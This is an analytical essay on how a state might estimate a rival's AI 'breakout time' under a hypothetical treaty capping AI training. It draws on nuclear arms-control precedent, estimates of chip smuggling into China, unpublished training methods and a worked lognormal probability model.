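# Uncertainty about a rival state's AI breakout time and worst-case planning

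## What breakout time measures and why a rival can only estimate it

When two states agree to cap the training of artificial intelligence (AI), each has to judge how long the other would take to gain the forbidden capability after deciding to break the agreement. Arms control specialists call this breakout time. Neither state can observe the other's breakout time, because it depends on how many AI chips the other holds, some of which it may have hidden, and on research methods that leave little physical trace. Each government therefore has to work from an estimate, and a cautious one may plan for the shortest breakout time it finds plausible.

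No such cap exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither step limits training. Detailed proposals for a limit include a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the two countries audit each other's data centres and pause AI development for some years at the level of top human experts. The success of any such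 agreement would depend on timing.

### The warning margin

Breakout time matters in comparison with two other intervals. Detection time runs from the start of a violation to the point where other parties are confident that it is happening. Response time is what those parties then need to stop the violation or offset it, for instance by restarting their own programmes. What remains is the warning margin:

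warning margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

If the margin is negative, the violator finishes first.

Suppose state A believes it would need seven months to be sure that state B was cheating and three more to restart its own training. A would have two months to spare if B's breakout time were twelve months, but would be two months too late if it were eight. That four-month difference in how quickly B could break out determines whether A can rely on the agreement, even though B has not cheated in either case and A's inspectors are equally good in both.

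Subtracting detection time from breakout time can overstate the margin, because breakout time starts when a state decides to break out, while detection time starts only when it commits a forbidden act. If the state first spends two months on permitted preparation, such as hiring researchers or designing a training run, it uses up two months of its breakout time before there is any violation to detect. The true margin is then two months smaller than the subtraction gives.

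The margin can also shrink while both sides comply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower who both pause, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level, rather than six, because much of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer spread as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, at a rate that Gan assumes doubles the stock every six months. A follower that starts cheating after one year of compliance therefore needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Detection that takes ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but 1.4 months too late a year later, even if the leader can respond instantly. Gan took the inputs from a scenario and does not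 offer them as estimates of any real country, so the downward trend deserves more weight than the specific figures.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of breakout time is older than its use for Iran, where most readers will have met it. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned nationwide missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they wrote the terms so that building such a defence would take several years of visible work, and neither side could break out faster than the other could respond. The same reasoning determined how much verification was enough. A CIA paper on verifying SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic arms, called verification adequate if it made timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. In 1985 Krass, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded from almost forty years of experience that the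 only standard that could sustain a workable system was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Both standards require a positive warning margin against significant violations, but they don't require inspectors to catch every violation.

In the debate over Iran, breakout took on a narrower, technical sense. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that breakout time commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* puts this at about 27 kilograms of uranium, enriched until more than 90 percent of it is the isotope U-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor civilian nuclear programmes, calls this amount a "significant quantity". The Arms Control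 Association's *Appendix D* stresses that the milestone is enough uranium gas for one bomb, and that designing and building the explosive device comes afterwards. Analysts chose the earlier milestone because making the material is arguably the hardest step, and because the measure is meant to show when others lose the chance to intervene. Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes breakout as reaching weapons capability before diplomacy or force can prevent it.

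The Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group, says breakout time should measure how long the United States and others would have to react if Iran expelled its inspectors and rushed for a bomb. Breakout time equals reaction time only if those countries know at once that the rush has begun. They would easily notice the expulsion of inspectors, but a secret plant may run for years undetected.

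### Open and covert breakout

In an open breakout, a state leaves the agreement, or stops pretending to keep it, and races. In a covert breakout, which the nuclear literature often calls "sneak-out", it stays in the agreement and cheats in secret. Reuters' *Big powers aim to tackle any Iran bomb sneakout risk* (2014) describes the standard covert route, in which Iran builds an enrichment plant and hides it from inspectors, who at the time could visit only declared sites.

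The nuclear record suggests that states cheat in secret. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, counted six states that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they were obliged to report, and none had tried to seize declared material that inspectors were monitoring. Acton argues that the IAEA watches declared sites so well that a cheat would be foolish to use them, and that American negotiators should therefore have cared less about the number of declared centrifuges and more about finding undeclared ones.

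This is good evidence that states tend to cheat at secret sites when inspectors watch the declared ones. It is weaker evidence that open breakout needs no attention, since tight limits on declared plants may be the reason nobody tried it. A state can also take one route after the other. North Korea worked in secret and then withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

Open and covert breakouts reduce the warning margin in different ways. A state that breaks out openly can use all its resources, so its breakout time is short, but other states detect it almost immediately and have nearly the whole interval to respond. A covert project is slower because it can use only the resources the state has managed to hide, but most of the interval may pass before any other state is sure of it.

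Both routes appear in the proposals for AI. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects that the two governments could trace about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author of the plan puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at around 20 percent, and cites a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent for the deal breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. So the people who have worked on this in most detail worry more about collapse than about cheating, which is nearly the reverse of Acton's emphasis. The difference arises partly because a deal can decay without anybody breaking out, and partly from the assumption that chips are easy to trace. All of these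 figures are judgments about an agreement that nobody has tried.

Negotiators can slow the open route by writing a notice period into the treaty, though a state that means to cheat will not give notice. The 2025 draft treaty sets this period at twelve months, during which the departing state would help to remove its large chip clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, based on a rough breakout calculation. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead of that state. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and a faster builder would call for a shorter notice period.

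### Chips, training and the forbidden capability

Developers train a large AI model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting it until its outputs improve. Training runs on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and its size is usually stated as the total number of arithmetic operations, called training computation or "compute". How quickly a state can train a model to a given capability depends on its chips, which determine how fast it can perform the computation, and on its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computation.

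A hypothetical example shows how secret research progress and hidden chips combine to shorten breakout time. Suppose the forbidden capability takes 1,200 units of computation with published methods, and a state has declared spare chips that can perform 100 units a month. Training would take twelve months. If the state's researchers have secretly found methods that are twice as efficient, it would take six. If the state also has twice as many spare chips as its rival believes, it would take three. The rival would still expect twelve months because its estimate uses the published methods and the declared chips.

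Research is less mechanical than a single training run. A laboratory has to find out what works, and extra chips speed that up less than proportionally. In Gan's model, quadrupling research computation only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Even so, when Gan gives the follower as much computation as the leader, the twelve months fall to 4.4. The size of a rival's chip stock therefore matters a great deal, and it is uncertain even without an agreement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

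AI breakout time is also harder to estimate because AI has no measurable endpoint comparable to a bomb's worth of enriched uranium. Nuclear analysts disagreed about how fast Iran's centrifuges would run, but they mostly agreed on that endpoint. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and the amount needed for a bomb is the same in every country. A treaty on AI could limit training computation, which inspectors can in principle add up. But as Finke points out, capability would still rise under such a cap because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models trained within it. *Introducing Plan A* says that an AI requiring a city-sized data centre today may one day need only the hardware of a university laboratory. A state could then reach the capability that worried the negotiators without exceeding the treaty's limit.

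The treaty could instead set its limit by capability, such as a model's ability to match top human experts in every scientific field. That is closer to what the parties fear, but much harder to measure. Someone has to choose the tests, and two governments can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has reached the limit.

Even a clearly defined finishing line may not mark the point at which the follower becomes dangerous. Gan counts the follower as successful once it passes the level at which the leader paused. Yet in one run of the model, the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause while the leader waits, and the leader still gets first to the higher milestone, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In that case, the follower's breakout matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. There is a similar gap between having enough uranium for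 a bomb and having a bomb, but nuclear engineers know roughly which steps remain. Two analysts who agreed completely about a country's chips could still report different breakout times because they were using different finishing lines.

### Capability, intention and violation

Breakout time measures a state's capability, specifically how fast it could reach the forbidden level if it tried. A rival may also be unsure whether the state intends to try and whether a violation has already begun. People often confuse these three questions when they argue. "They could do it in six months" easily becomes "they are going to do it", and then "they have probably started".

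Breakout time, intention and compliance each require different evidence. The Arms Control Association observes that every country has a breakout timeline, including countries with no interest in a bomb, so a short timeline proves nothing about intention. A decision to build weapons depends on politics, the threats a government perceives and what it expects to gain or lose. Verification is meant to detect whether a violation has begun. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run undetectable AI projects. But even proof that a state is complying today would not show how long it would take to break out. Estimates of breakout time stay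 uncertain even with inspectors in place. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), written while the IAEA was still reporting on Iran's stockpile every quarter, an analyst said that nobody speculating in public knew the country's current breakout time.

In practice, capability and intention affect each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an AI agreement depends on how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. A state that could finish before anyone responded has more to gain from cheating, and its rival knows this. A rival that fears the state's capability can therefore become suspicious of its intentions without any new evidence about them.

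This raises the question of whether uncertainty about capability alone can make an agreement fail. Suppose that A and B would both rather keep their agreement than race, and that each is fairly confident the other feels the same. Inspectors have found no violation, because there is none. A still cannot tell whether B would need eight months or twenty-four to break out, and if B needs only eight, A would respond too late.

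## What a state cannot see: hidden chips, unpublished methods and unreleased models

A's estimate of B's breakout time depends on how many chips B holds, how efficiently B can train on them and how good B's best model already is. If training takes up most of the breakout, a threefold underestimate of the chips or the efficiency is enough to make A expect twenty-four months when B needs about eight. Chips are the easiest of the three to estimate, because somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power them.

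### Chips on the books

Analysts usually begin with sales. Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and the press, as *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. With similar data, its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, gives a higher figure. It estimates that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. The two figures for China cover different periods and treat ownership differently, and the first also leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points on Epoch AI's median estimate.

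A broader count includes machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, and estimates a total equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The South China Morning Post, as relayed in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), estimated rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented machines should count for less in a breakout than chips at home, since the countries that host them could cut off access.

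### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling into China have risen sharply. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled AI chips that year, or possibly a few thousand. In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine American export controls. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Part of the increase was real growth in smuggling, since CNAS had predicted in 2023 that larger operations would follow. But a government that had based its breakout estimate on the 2023 figure would have been far off within two years.

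Epoch AI's April 2026 range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, has a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that left the legal supply chain. Together these allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them in a case against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Epoch AI then guesses that between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion comes to light. Dividing 300,000 by those fractions gives a total of between 375,000 and three million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for allegations that prove false or shipments that never arrived.

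The second route multiplies the number of vendors in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Both inputs are uncertain, and Epoch AI's ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. This route gives a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The agreement is encouraging, but both routes depend on what journalists and prosecutors found, and neither would capture well the chips a state imported through its own intelligence service. Epoch AI based the crucial detection rate partly on estimates that 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud are detected, but nobody knows whether the rate for chip smuggling is similar.

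Trade statistics can help estimate smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion corresponded to about 80,000 chips. At that rate, the Malaysian gap would represent very roughly 100,000 chips, which is within the published range but doesn't narrow it much.

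Even the manufacturer has trouble tracking its chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer".

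Huang also described Nvidia's attempt to check. Nvidia inspected the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and catalogued about 86,000. Huang said that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since developed software, called Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Nvidia had sales records, commercial leverage over Megaspeed and people on site, but still could not account for some 50,000 chips. The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but it does little to narrow Epoch AI's range.

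### Data centres seen from above

Chips have to run somewhere, and a large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. Images showed that villages had been demolished to make room for it. Cottier and Bye estimated that its AI equipment could draw up to 286 megawatts, and that it had about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. To find out what was in the buildings, they needed Huawei's own documents, which a state hiding a project would not publish. Those documents indicate servers designed for training and running large models.

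A hidden cluster could also blend in among China's many ordinary data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, and its own count covers more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts between them. The Horinger campus, one of China's largest by AI computing power, accounts for about 1 percent of that capacity, and a covert site a tenth as large would account for about 0.1 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. It left China out of its projection to 2030.

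Power use does not reveal chips that nobody has switched on. Huang testified that computers often sit in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. A state preparing to break out could leave them in their boxes for longer, and they would draw no electricity and give off no heat until the project began.

### What China can make for itself

China's own production is the least uncertain part of the chip estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures the Hudson Institute cites, estimates Huawei's output for the year at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The top of that range is 2.6 times the bottom, but it is still only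 about 2 percent of American output.

The main bottleneck in China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, which export controls make hard for China to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, because Huawei's chips get less computation out of their memory than Nvidia's do. For this decade at least, secret chip production in China is therefore a smaller worry than a hidden stockpile of imported chips.

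### Methods that a few people can keep

A training method is information, such as a filter that removes useless text from the training data, a better order for presenting that data, or a new rule for adjusting the model after each error. It can fit on a laptop and be known to only a handful of engineers. The engineers need chips to test it, but from outside the building a test looks like any other job on the same machines, including jobs that an agreement permits.

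Outsiders can measure only published methods, or infer the rest from released models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* brings together three well-known estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed at a gain of about fourfold a year, equivalent to halving about every six months, and Gundlach and colleagues measured about threefold, equivalent to halving about every seven and a half months.

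A direct experiment in September 2026 found slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and tested the models on mostly multiple-choice questions. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. But Patel and Han worked at a tiny fraction of a leading laboratory's scale, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms help more as the amount of computation grows. Their result is therefore probably too low for a frontier project, and it also leaves out everything that companies have not published.

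An unusual disclosure in November 2026 showed how much outsiders may miss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released measurements of the company's pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training, so lower is better. He acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that, across the 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders had used the resulting models for months, but they saw the change in trend only nine months after it began, and only because OpenAI chose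 to publish the data.

Analysts disagree about its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare chips at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small body of text. Loss also falls when a developer uses more chips, so the sevenfold figure is not a rate of algorithmic progress. The explanation matters a great deal to a rival because a one-off recovery will end, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep shortening OpenAI's path to any given capability. Analysts disagree even with OpenAI's own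 measurements available, and they would do no better with a laboratory that publishes nothing.

Pretraining loss can also stay flat while capability rises. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for good answers. Mowshowitz finds little change in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

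In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. An agreement that capped training computation might likewise shift a state's effort from computation, which inspectors can count, to training methods, which they cannot.

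### Why old chips become more dangerous

Better methods let a state do more with the chips it already has. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years the same chips can do the work that once took *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times as many. Suppose B has hidden 100,000 chips and keeps up with the best methods. After two years, those chips can do the work that once took 900,000 if efficiency triples each year, or 1.6 million if it quadruples. Even at the slower rate that Patel and Han's experiment implies, they can do the work that once took about 350,000.

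So a hidden stock of chips that an inspector correctly judged harmless on the day of signing could be dangerous two years later, even if B had acquired no new chips. The calculation assumes that B gets the new methods, by reading what others publish, stealing them or doing the research itself. If an agreement stopped frontier research everywhere, methods would improve more slowly, and so the old chips would gain value more slowly.

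### Public models and private ones

To avoid these difficulties, a government might try to judge a rival by its products. The most convenient comparison is between proprietary models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a public proprietary model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measurements are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months from Epoch AI's data and 4.4 months from METR's.

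These are lags between published models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is further ahead of the newest one on sale. What a rival needs to know is

true lag = public lag + leader's private lead − follower's private lead

where each private lead is the time between a developer's best public model and its best unreleased one. Suppose the public lag is three months and each private lead could be anything up to six. The follower could be nine months behind the leader or three months ahead of it. A precise public lag does nothing to reduce that spread.

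Commercial developers have a reason to release their best work, because they are competing for customers, but a government project does not. Under an agreement that froze the frontier, releases of stronger models would stop, and the public lag would no longer be evidence of secret progress or the lack of it.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, and outsiders quickly had to revise their estimates of China's AI progress. Many American commentators had assumed that Chinese laboratories were further behind. Investors took R1, and the low training cost DeepSeek had reported for the model it was built on, as a sign that advanced AI might need fewer expensive chips, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply.

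The gap was ordinary. R1 was 130 days behind the first proprietary model to match its score, by Raschka's measure, and several leading open models released before and since have been two to six months behind. R1's efficiency was ordinary too. Its underlying model, V3, came out 21 months after OpenAI's GPT-4 and outperformed it on many tasks. By a common estimate, V3 used about a sixth of the computation. If the computation needed halves every eight months, it should fall about sixfold in 21 months. An analyst who trusted the published trend could have predicted that somebody would train such a model with about that much computation.

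It was hard to predict that DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company working under export controls, would need only a few months to match a kind of reasoning model whose training OpenAI had kept secret. This suggests that keeping a method secret may delay a capable rival without stopping it.

Some of the alarm over R1 also came about a year and a half too early. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider the open models of summer 2026 capable of many of the tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

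DeepSeek's resources were still in dispute more than eighteen months after R1, even though outsiders could download the model and read the company's papers. In August 2026 analysts were still trying to learn about its chips from a leaked transcript in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether those remarks are plausible, along with a claim by another Chinese company, Meituan, that it trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips.

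### Which unknowns matter most

We can compare the unknowns by how each alone would change the same estimate. Suppose state A believes that a covert project in state B, using smuggled chips, would need twelve months, nearly all of it for training.

| Unknown | What A assumes | What could be true | Twelve months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | B uses published methods | B is a year ahead of them, at three- to fourfold a year | 3 to 4 months |
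| Smuggled chips | Epoch AI's median, 660,000 | The top of its range, 1.6 million | 5 months |
| Unreleased models | B's best model is public | B has a private model that saves four months' work | 8 months |
| Chinese chip output | The middle of the Institute for Progress range | The top of the range | 11 months |

The last row assumes that Huawei's chips supply a quarter of the project's computing power. The one-year lead in methods and the four-month head start are illustrative figures, since nobody outside a laboratory has measured either. A small secret team would struggle to get a year ahead of the whole industry, but a state whose companies had stopped publishing before the agreement might already have that lead.

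The gap between the effects of unpublished methods and hidden chips is probably wider than the table suggests. In an open breakout, B would also use its legal chips, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures. The same error about smuggling would then cut the breakout time from twelve months only to eight. Extra chips also help less than proportionally if the project needs research as well as training. In Gan's model, where four times the computation doubles the pace, the covert project in the table would need nearly eight months rather than five.

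Unreleased models could matter most if B's private model already has the forbidden capability on the day the agreement takes effect, because the breakout time would then be zero, however few chips B has hidden. That danger is greatest at the start, while the uncertainty about methods grows for as long as secret research continues. After two years at the same rates, a twelve-month training run would shrink to between three and six weeks, which is less time than B would need to unpack and connect the computers.

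## Writing a rival's breakout time as a probability distribution

Those calculations change one unknown at a time, but A is unsure of all of them. B may have more chips than A believes but ordinary methods, or few chips but excellent methods. A probability distribution accounts for every such combination by assigning a probability to each possible breakout time, so A can say, for instance, that B has a one-in-six chance of finishing within 90 days. To build one, A needs a formula for breakout time, a range for each uncertain input and a judgment about whether errors in those inputs tend to be correlated.

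For a project that consists mainly of one large training run, the formula is:

breakout time = setup time + required computation ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation × algorithmic advantage)

Setup time is the time needed for work that must be done before the run starts, such as connecting the machines and preparing the data. Required computation is the number of operations the run would take with published methods. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that they reach during the run. It is below one because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Algorithmic advantage is the state's algorithmic efficiency divided by that of published methods.

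### A worked example

Suppose the forbidden run takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations and B has hidden 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. If B uses published methods and the chips run at 40 percent utilisation, they perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and finish the run in 25 million seconds, or 289 days. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

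A is unsure about two of them. It is 90 percent confident that the number of chips is between 20,000 and 500,000, a factor of five either side of 100,000. It is equally confident that B's methods are between three times worse and three times better than the published ones. Published estimates of chip numbers also span wide ranges. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips could have made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024.

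If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about seven in either direction, rather than fifteen, because both are unlikely to be extreme at once. A's 90 percent range for B's breakout time therefore runs from 41 days to about 2,030 days (five and a half years). B has about a 16 percent chance of finishing within 90 days.

The example treats the required computation as known, which is reasonable if the treaty forbids training runs above a stated size. If the treaty forbids a capability instead, the required computation is also a guess, and possibly the most important one. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* argues that a national American project could do a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027. If the capability A fears required a run of that size, B's 100,000 chips would take about 158 years to complete it.

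### Why the distribution is lopsided

Because the formula multiplies and divides its inputs, an error in one of them scales the answer. If B has twice as many chips as A thinks, training takes 145 days; if it has half as many, training takes 579 days. These errors are proportionally equal, but the first brings the breakout forward by 145 days and the second delays it by 289. Short breakout times are therefore bunched together, while long ones spread out over years. The mean in the example is 584 days, twice the median, so an official who asked for the average breakout time would be falsely reassured.

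Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The sum of several independent errors tends towards the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has that distribution. In a normal distribution, 90 percent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. On the logarithmic scale, the example therefore has standard deviations of ln 5 ÷ 1.645 = 0.978 for chips and ln 3 ÷ 1.645 = 0.668 for methods. Because the errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the standard deviation for the training time is √(0.978² + 0.668²) = 1.185. The 5th percentile is then 289 × e<sup>−1.645 × 1.185</sup>, or 41 days.

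Published estimates of Chinese computing power have a similar shape, with a long upper tail. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is 2.3 times the bottom of its 90 percent range, and the top is 2.4 times the median. For ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, the two ratios are 1.6 and 1.7. Epoch AI partly built in this shape by choosing lognormal distributions for several inputs. It attributes the long upper tail of its grey-market estimate to multiplying an uncertain number of vendors by an uncertain volume per vendor. Because chips are in the denominator of the breakout formula, a long upper tail in the estimate of a rival's chips means a higher chance of a very short breakout time.

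### Setup time and errors that go together

Suppose B also needs 30 days of setup that extra chips and better methods cannot shorten. The median rises only slightly, from 289 days to 319, but the 5th percentile rises from 41 days to 71, and the chance of a breakout within 90 days falls from 16 percent to 9. A fixed delay matters most when everything else goes well for the violator. An analyst who leaves it out because a month seems trivial in a nine-month project will badly overstate the danger of a fast breakout.

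Correlated errors can have the opposite effect. A's errors about chips and methods may well share a cause. If B has a competent security service, it has probably hidden both well, and if A's spies haven't got close to the programme, they have seen neither. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the 5th percentile drops from 41 days to 27, but the median doesn't change.

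| Assumption | Median | 5th percentile | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no setup time | 289 days | 41 days | 16% |
| Independent errors, 30 days of setup | 319 days | 71 days | 9% |
| Correlation of 0.5, no setup time | 289 days | 27 days | 21% |
| Correlation of 0.5, 30 days of setup | 319 days | 57 days | 14% |
| Perfect correlation, no setup time | 289 days | 19 days | 24% |

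The correlation could also be negative, because a state that is short of chips has more reason to find efficient methods. With no setup time, a correlation of −0.5 would raise the 5th percentile to 70 days. Nobody has enough data on covert AI projects to measure the correlation, so an analyst has to choose it by considering what could make A wrong.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting total. Epoch AI split 2025 into three periods because a temporary American ban on one type of chip had changed the market. Drawing each period independently would have let high draws in one period offset low draws in another, making the yearly total look too certain. Epoch AI therefore added a random shock common to all three periods.

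However, it averaged its two estimates of the total. The count of diverted chips gave a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the grey-market estimate gave 230,000 to 2.3 million. The average runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either range and almost exactly what averaging two independent estimates would give. But both estimates rely on the same kind of reporting, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. If their errors rose and fell together, the combined range would be roughly 200,000 to almost two million. The difference is modest, but a worried rival would look at the top of the range.

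### Adding caution to caution

A planner who wants a cautious estimate may use a cautious value for every input to the formula. In the example, the planner would assume that B has five times as many chips as expected and methods three times as good. Training would then take 289 days ÷ 15, or about 19 days.

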